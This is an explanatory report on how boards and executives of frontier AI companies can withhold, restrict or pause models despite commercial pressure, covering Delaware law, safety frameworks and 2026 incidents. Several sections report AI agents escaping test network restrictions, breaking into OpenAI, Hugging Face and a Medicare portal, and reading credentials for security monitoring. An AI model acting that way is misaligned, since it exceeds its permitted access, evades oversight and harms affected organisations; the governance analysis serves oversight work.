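# How AI company boards and executives can halt a frontier AI system against commercial pressure

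## What a halt is and who could order one

A halt is a decision by a company's leadership to withhold, restrict, withdraw or stop training an AI system, usually because someone has found that the system can do serious harm or that the company cannot control it. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Only a few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Training one requires a very large computation to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

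The pressure against halting is mostly commercial. Frontier companies commit to buying computing power years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone had entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Companies must pay for this computing power whether or not their newest model is on sale, and rivals keep releasing theirs.

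### Four kinds of halt

A company can withhold a finished model from release. The weights remain on the company's servers, and it can still train a successor and continue internal deployment, meaning use of the model by its own staff and systems.

A company can also restrict a model, either by giving access only to chosen customers or by blocking some of the model's abilities for everyone else. This keeps some revenue coming in, but other organisations can still use the model, so safety depends on how well the company vetted those customers and whether the blocks work.

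Withdrawing a model that customers already use is more disruptive, because they have built products on it. The company's own staff may keep using the model after customers lose access. Withdrawal works only while the company controls the computers the model runs on. If the company has published the weights, everyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy.

Finally, a company can pause training or internal deployment. Released models keep running, so customers may notice nothing for months. The commercial harm comes later, when the company's next model is late. A company can make either pause without the other, for example by stopping a training run while still letting staff use the version already trained.

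Withholding a model from release, the focus of much public argument about AI safety, leaves a large part of the danger in place. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) locates the risks in development itself, when a system could escape control or thieves could steal it. Events in 2026 bore out at least the first concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that between May and July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pausing the training and testing could have prevented this harm, but withholding the models from release would not have.

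### Who holds power in a company

Almost all the leading developers are Delaware companies, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, so Delaware law determines who may order a halt. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. A majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum can act for the board unless the company's own rules require more. The board can also delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, so a safety committee of two or three directors can block a release if the board has given it that authority, but not if its role is only advisory.

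The board hires and fires the chief executive. The chief executive and the other executives, together called management, run the company from day to day and usually approve training runs and releases. The Delaware statute does not reserve these decisions to the board, so directors who want to make them have to claim that power in advance.

Shareholders have no general right to order a product off the market, but holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. (Where directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise.) Some companies issue shares with extra votes, which can give one person most of the votes without most of the ownership. LexPlug's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* describes how Mark Zuckerberg has majority voting control of Meta through such a structure.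 If a controlling founder opposes a halt, it may last only until he replaces the directors who ordered it.

A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. A company can use this to keep ordinary investors from controlling its board. Another body may therefore have power over the directors. At Anthropic this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) describes as financially disinterested. At OpenAI it is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

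Lenders have no vote by default, but they can bargain for one when a company runs short of cash. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, recounts the plaintiffs' allegations that this happened at MPower, a student lender. MPower had agreed with its creditors to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 and was going to fall short. Two funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million more. In exchange, they got seven board seats between them, a veto over hiring or firing managers, and the right to turn their debt into shares, which would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. An AI company whose loans carry a similar cash requirement could lose control of the decision to halt in the same way if halting meant giving up a large part of its revenue.

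### What the law forbids, permits and requires

Delaware law leaves directors free to order a costly halt, and almost as free not to order one.

Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. In an ordinary company, this means seeking long-term value for its shareholders, and directors may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that because most investors own a slice of the whole economy, directors who serve them must avoid harming it. The court rejected this argument in 2024 and upheld what the law firm Morris James (2024) calls the "single-firm model". An ordinary board that halts an AI model to protect outsiders therefore also needs a reason based on the company's own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits, regulatory action or a loss of customer trust. Such a reason should seldom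 be hard to find if the AI model is seriously dangerous.

Courts rarely intervene in any case. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with due care, even if it turned out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest. State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this rule the centrepiece of the state's corporate law. The usual standard for a lack of care is gross negligence, which Cook describes as close to recklessness. Directors could lose this deference if most of them stood to gain personally from the halt, for example through shares in a rival.

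A charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, so they don't need a commercial reason to order a halt that serves that purpose. OpenAI had this kind of board in 2023. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board had no duty to earn investors a return and that investors could not vote it out.

Public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, fall in between. They are for-profit companies, but Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter, without assigning weights to them. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

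MPower was also a public benefit corporation, and the suit over its rescue shows how much discretion the directors of such a company have. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected to the deal in writing and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved it without one. Cook dismissed the suit in July 2026. He tied the "sound judgment" condition to the law of corporate waste, under which a decision fails only if the company got literally nothing for what it gave. A board that halted a model over the objections of most shareholders could hope for similar protection in court, though those shareholders could still vote the directors out at the next election. Cook also concluded that directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation don't have the duty ordinary directors have simply to get the best price. If a halt left a laboratory so weak that it had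 to sell itself, its board could consider which buyer would keep the model halted.

The same legal protection covers a board that releases the model. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, so a director whose wealth depends on the launch may vote for it. The people whom the model endangers cannot enforce the balancing requirement, because the statute gives directors no duty to them. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million if that is less. Public benefit status therefore protects a board that wants to halt a model but does very little to make an unwilling board do so.

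The law requires a halt when carrying on would be illegal, because directors may not knowingly have the company break the law for profit. Directors also have a duty of oversight, which lawyers call *Caremark* after the 1996 case that established it. According to Stanford Law School, directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore what it reports.

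The leading case on a board's duty to oversee safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court decision about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. The decision recounts that a listeria outbreak in 2015 led the company to recall all its products, lay off over a third of its workforce and halt production at every plant, though only after the contamination had spread. The court let shareholders sue the directors for failing to oversee food safety. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2019) concluded that a board may breach its duty of loyalty if it leaves such compliance entirely to management.

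Boeing is closer to the situation of an AI company with a model already in use. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. In 2021 a Delaware judge ruled that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the board had no proper safety oversight before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The case settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. The alleged breach was a failure to monitor safety and respond to warnings, and the ruling did not establish a general duty to ground aircraft. A board that studies a warning in good faith and decides to carry on has probably met its duty.

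Shareholders also have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness, and nobody knows whether courts will treat AI safety as they treated listeria. Stanford Law School notes that no court has yet held AI safety to be "mission critical", the label that triggers stricter expectations of board oversight. Delaware judges dismissed a similar claim over the 2020 hacking of the software company SolarWinds because the complaint did not show bad faith, and they have not held directors liable for failing to monitor pure business risk unless there was bad faith. California's SB 53 may make it harder for a board that neglects catastrophic risks to call them a business matter, because it requires developers of the largest models to publish a plan for those risks and report their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. Executives can be liable too, since a 2023 ruling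 about McDonald's recognised that officers must report warning signs in their own area to the board.

### From formal authority to a halt that holds

If a board dismisses the chief executive, the training run continues and the model keeps answering customers until someone with access to the machines intervenes. To halt the system this way, the board needs a successor willing to give the order and engineers willing to carry it out. The board can also order the halt itself and leave the chief executive in place. A company's rules may be clear about the power to dismiss and vague about the power to order a halt, or the reverse, so a reader checking whether a company could halt a system should look for both.

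Either decision can also be reversed after a valid vote. OpenAI's board was within its rights when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had threatened to quit. The investors had no board seats, but Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino that "they have a lot to say because they provide the capital", and Microsoft also supplied the computing power.

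Rosenbacke and colleagues gave the most useful definition of what was missing in October 2026. They define control as belonging to identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, all while this can still change the outcome, and who are held accountable if they fail to act. The power to recommend a stop does not count. They also separate technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact shut the system down, from institutional control, which is whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be shut down. When a step cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights, control exists only before that step is taken.

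An organisation chart does not show whether a company meets the time condition. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. For about two months, the company's leaders could have ordered a stop but did not know enough to see that they should. *Who Can Say No?* argues from governance theory and from older institutions such as bank supervision, and it concedes that the theory does not prove its proposed remedies would work. The definition is still a good test because outsiders can check what it requires, including whether anyone has ever used the stop or tried it out.

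A lasting halt involves several steps, roughly in this order. First, staff who notice a problem warn people with the power to act. Those people do better if they have already agreed on the thresholds for a halt and who must sign the order, and if some of the power to stop lies outside management. If the chief executive resists, the board may have to replace them. Employees, investors, commercial partners and sometimes a parent company can then each undo the decision. How the company carries out the halt depends on whether the model is awaiting release, in training or already in use by customers who depend on it, and the process goes better if the company has budgeted for the loss and rehearsed the shutdown. The company then has to wait while its rivals carry on, and decide what would justify a restart.

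## Getting the danger in front of the people who decide

A warning about a frontier model usually starts with an engineer or tester who sees the model do something in a test that it should not be able to do, or who finds unauthorised traffic in a log. They tell a manager, who takes the matter to whatever group reviews safety if it looks serious. From there it goes to the chief executive, who largely decides what the board hears. Directors work part-time and don't read logs, so most of what they know about a model comes from the executives whose plans a halt would upset.

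OpenAI is the best-documented case of this chain breaking, partly because its former directors testified under oath in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued CEO Sam Altman, Microsoft and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that the trial opened in April 2026 and that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman. But the suit was about the mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman kept his directors properly informed.

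### What OpenAI's directors heard before November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board first. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director, said in an interview that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (reproduced in *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*). Altman appears to have accepted this, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and hardly anyone expected it to be so popular, which partly excuses the silence. But if management judges which releases directors need to hear about, the board will miss the ones whose importance management underrates.

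Toner also complained that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. The fund held $175 million, and its profits would not have gone to OpenAI's investors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Altman answered that he did not benefit from the fund. Even if he didn't, directors who rely on a chief executive's advice about a launch should know what that executive owns.

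The allegations about safety approvals are more relevant to halting a system. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documentation and found that only one had been approved, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* describes a video deposition for the Musk trial in which Tasha McCauley, also a director at the time, gave a similar account. Toner and McCauley both voted to remove Altman, so they are not independent witnesses, but OpenAI could disprove their claim by producing the other two approvals.

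Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that the model ran there through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. One director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended that meeting without mentioning the test, according to Windows Central's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

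According to an article on the site Sarkari Forms, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a safety review before a launch in India. That claim may have been his explanation, but she named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, so she may have been describing a second episode or merging the two.

In a general reply to Toner, quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI said an independent review had found that the board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding is about why the directors dismissed Altman, and it doesn't settle whether they had a safety problem. Directors who can't rely on a chief executive's reports have one, whether or not they describe it that way. The review may also have missed evidence from staff. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report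 that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators.

Accurate reports would have solved only part of the problem. Toner and McCauley felt they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky the GPT models were, according to TBPN Digest, and the board spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add.

### The delays of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had a different board and a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions as part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The failures that came to light that year happened lower in the company. People or systems had recorded the evidence, but the company was slow to understand it or pass it on.

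The clearest example of delay is the unauthorised agent traffic that engineers noticed in May and an audit explained in July. The public record gives only the months, so the delay was between 31 and 91 days. Some staff had also been worried about security and model monitoring before agents escaped their tests, and had told executives so, the New York Times reported on 29 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*.

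OpenAI was slow to recognise what had happened even after the agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI got in touch that day to ask about the breach. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began revoking stolen credentials. It contacted Hugging Face again the next day about Hugging Face credentials it had found, and only then, nine days after the attack began, did it realise that the two incidents were the same, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had meanwhile been able to read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company should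 therefore be wary of relying on alarms that its agents can reach.

OpenAI then searched its old logs and also found that one of its agents, asked to research medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

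| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the e-mail | 84 |
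| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies | 92 |

OpenAI failed to detect what the agent had done for 54 days, then chose to wait another 29 before giving a warning. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI sent its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which helps explain why the news took another nine days to reach the top of the government. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

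The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

These dates mostly show how long outsiders waited. The date the directors heard matters more for a halt, and the same instinct to gather all the facts first can delay that too. If a board hears about a breach only after the investigation is complete, the company may have spent weeks running more agents under the same conditions.

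### Staff who warn

Employees can go around an executive who doesn't pass on a warning, but doing so is risky. At OpenAI in 2024, the risk was financial. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* recounts that the company's exit agreements banned departing staff from disparaging it for life and tied the ban to equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released most former employees from them. Such agreements deprive a board of some of its best witnesses, people who have just resigned over safety and no longer have a promotion to protect.

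California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle the gravest safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Those employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives staff a route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill, but quarterly reporting is slow when AI agents can break into another company in a weekend. The act does not protect an employee who takes a concern to a newspaper or a private evaluator.

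In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute centred on dealings with private evaluators. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, while they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been arguing that AI companies should agree to avoid designs that stop people from reading a model's written reasoning.

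*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the firings. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the design of OpenAI's newest model, and OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later the company fired all three.

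OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, it said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement. A spokeswoman said that using the messaging app Signal was not approved, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

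The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

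Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was. Frontier companies have secrets worth guarding, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules too. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may deter other staff from speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns and to talk to third parties. He is not neutral, but OpenAI's board could check his claim with an anonymous staff survey.

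David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, was more concerned with how the company responds to problems it already knows about. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards after problems appear makes periodic failures inevitable. He blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. In such a culture, everyone who needs an accurate warning can get it and still put off the fix until after launch. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had cancelled the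 release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared.

### What a board can require

A board can fix much of this by resolution, without waiting for new laws. It can give its safety committee the right to question any safety employee without an executive in the room, and to see original test results and approvals. Toner found the missing approvals because she asked for the documents, and a director learned of the India test because an employee happened to mention it. Directors shouldn't have to rely on persistence or luck to get such information. The resolution also has to tell staff in writing which contacts with directors and outside evaluators the company permits, so that they know which conversations could get them fired.

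Rosenbacke and colleagues propose adding a written record of each important decision, completed before anyone acts on it. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An outside supervisor, but not the public, would see the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it. If an executive overrode a warning, the public summary would name that executive. A board could adopt a private version of this immediately, with its safety committee acting as the supervisor.

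Incident reports need a deadline, but what triggers a report matters just as much. A rule to report "serious" incidents would have done little in May 2026, because the engineers did not yet know that what they had seen was serious. A better trigger is something they can recognise without understanding it, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should be closed. This will produce false alarms, so the committee may want a short daily list, with full reports only on the cases it picks out. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of such an incident is narrow and may well exclude the Medicare breach. A board that might have to stop a training run needs a shorter deadline and a wider definition.

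The board should also hire some evaluators itself. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window left out the traffic in May and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened, which a board would most need to know about. The scope caused friction inside the company, according to Hindustan Times. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep intellectual property from the evaluators, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. In a later pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside OpenAI, METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

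Management has a fair reason to keep trade secrets out of a public report, but much less reason to keep them from its own directors. An evaluator who works for the board could give it the full findings and publish an edited version. Even then, the evaluator may not get all the access it needs. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but Anthropic employees are not allowed to share details of model architectures with them, because the company considers those details too likely to leak. Architecture determines whether people can read a model's reasoning, so the board would need another independent expert to examine it.

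Outside evaluators are present only temporarily, and many of the dangerous events of 2026 happened in routine internal work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which Balesni co-wrote before he joined OpenAI, proposes that companies set up two permanent bodies to supervise the internal use of their most advanced models: an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Before internal use begins, the company would also write a system card describing the model's abilities and safeguards for cleared staff and government agencies. If the company sent the same card to its directors, they would learn what a model can do before staff start using it.

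## Setting thresholds in advance and naming who signs

A company that waits until a model is finished to decide what would be too dangerous has to decide while customers are waiting. Companies therefore publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a requirement takes effect. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

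In that first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. A promise like this helps directors who want a halt, because they can point to a rule the company chose before it knew what the model would earn. It also lets staff see when executives depart from the rule.

But a company can rewrite its own framework, so who can change a threshold matters as much as who applies it. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause automatically, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026).

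### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research.

Each risk category has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

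OpenAI can keep training a High model as long as its security is strong enough, but it needs safeguards against severe harm before release. If the model is High in cybersecurity, then before staff use it on a large scale, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so it committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had. Read literally, this commitment lets OpenAI end the halt by specifying the safeguards. It would still need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

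OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold, for example in hacking. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, which may involve outside evaluators. If the model has crossed it, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or tighter conditions. The group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours restricting a model over stopping it.

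The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the procedure does not require management to tell the committee before a release, and a reversal afterwards may come too late. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which would be a stronger power than this procedure gives it.

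OpenAI has added checks since its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it added that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group and the committee "may" be involved in these decisions, so either could be left out of one.

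The August changes also include a rule for emergencies. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It did not say that they need an executive's approval. Under such a rule, the engineers who saw traffic they didn't understand in May 2026 would have had to stop the agents before investigating.

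OpenAI has not yet turned all of this into a settled policy. On 29 September it published practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The practices do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI described safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

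### How Anthropic's approach differs

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, announced on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), in force since 8 July, keeps that division. The recommendations for the industry are mostly that a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause a particular kind of catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting all of them alone.

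The threshold for automated research is the most precisely defined. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if hardware and better algorithms together normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, they would instead multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

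OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement appears harder to reach than Anthropic's. A model meets it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt until it has specified safeguards. When Anthropic's threshold is met, the company plans to do more security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. These measures might reveal a reason to halt, but they do not include a halt.

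Anthropic bases its decisions on Risk Reports, which describe its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the protections in place. They also explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that version 3.0 of the policy gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "veto points" on big advances in capability. But thezvi counts these among the policy's "soft" commitments and calls the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If they are real vetoes, any one of the four can stop such an advance, whereas at OpenAI a halt needs the chief executive's agreement or the board's intervention.

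| Framework and trigger | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Must training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High capability | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designated person | Board, with its Safety and Security Committee reviewing | No, but it needs strong security |
| OpenAI: Critical capability | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designated person | Board, with its Safety and Security Committee reviewing | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
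| OpenAI: alarm about a critical security boundary | Monitoring system raises the alarm | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified in the August announcement | The flagged activity must, unless the teams rule out a real breach within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic: automated research | Risk Report sets out the argument | Chief executive and chief science officer have veto points, according to thezvi | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust also have veto points, according to thezvi | Not automatically |

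Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (19 November 2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. The article is weak evidence because it is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. Even if it is right, activating the policy no longer commits Anthropic to a pause.

### When the person who signs also answers for revenue

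OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for the company's income and also has the final say on whether a dangerous model goes on sale. Management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. A member who recommends an expensive halt therefore depends on the managers who will bear its cost to reappoint them.

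A halt is possible despite this conflict. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. But these decisions followed an attack that had already embarrassed the company, so they are weaker evidence that executives would accept the same losses because of a test result alone.

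One reason to leave the decision with the chief executive is that they can move staff and computing power to fix the problem, and people will carry out their order. A board could keep that advantage and still limit the conflict by requiring its safety committee's consent before management releases a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice or removes a member of the group. It could also ask the chief executive to use the existing power to designate someone else to make the decision, ideally a person whose pay does not depend on sales.

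### How much "cannot rule out" leaves to judgement

Tests of dangerous capabilities are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming it. A model that fails an easy hacking test probably cannot break into a hardened system, but one that passes may still fail against a real target. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges this problem and says the company has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out. This is a sensible precaution because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

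Setting thresholds in advance still leaves much to judgement. Someone has to decide how hard to push the model in testing and how much doubt to accept. OpenAI makes the final decision through "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It says it has treated models as over the threshold when in doubt, but it doesn't promise always to do so.

OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, the model it was preparing in August 2026, was Critical in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It stressed that this assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical. If OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical, the framework would have required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It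 could argue that those requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, or that the halt did not yet apply. Either argument is plausible, even though the rule was meant to settle the matter in advance.

Anthropic faced the same uncertainty but drew a different conclusion. According to TuttoTech, the company's biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, and it argued that this made thresholds hard to use as clear red lines.

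### Fixed rules or discretion

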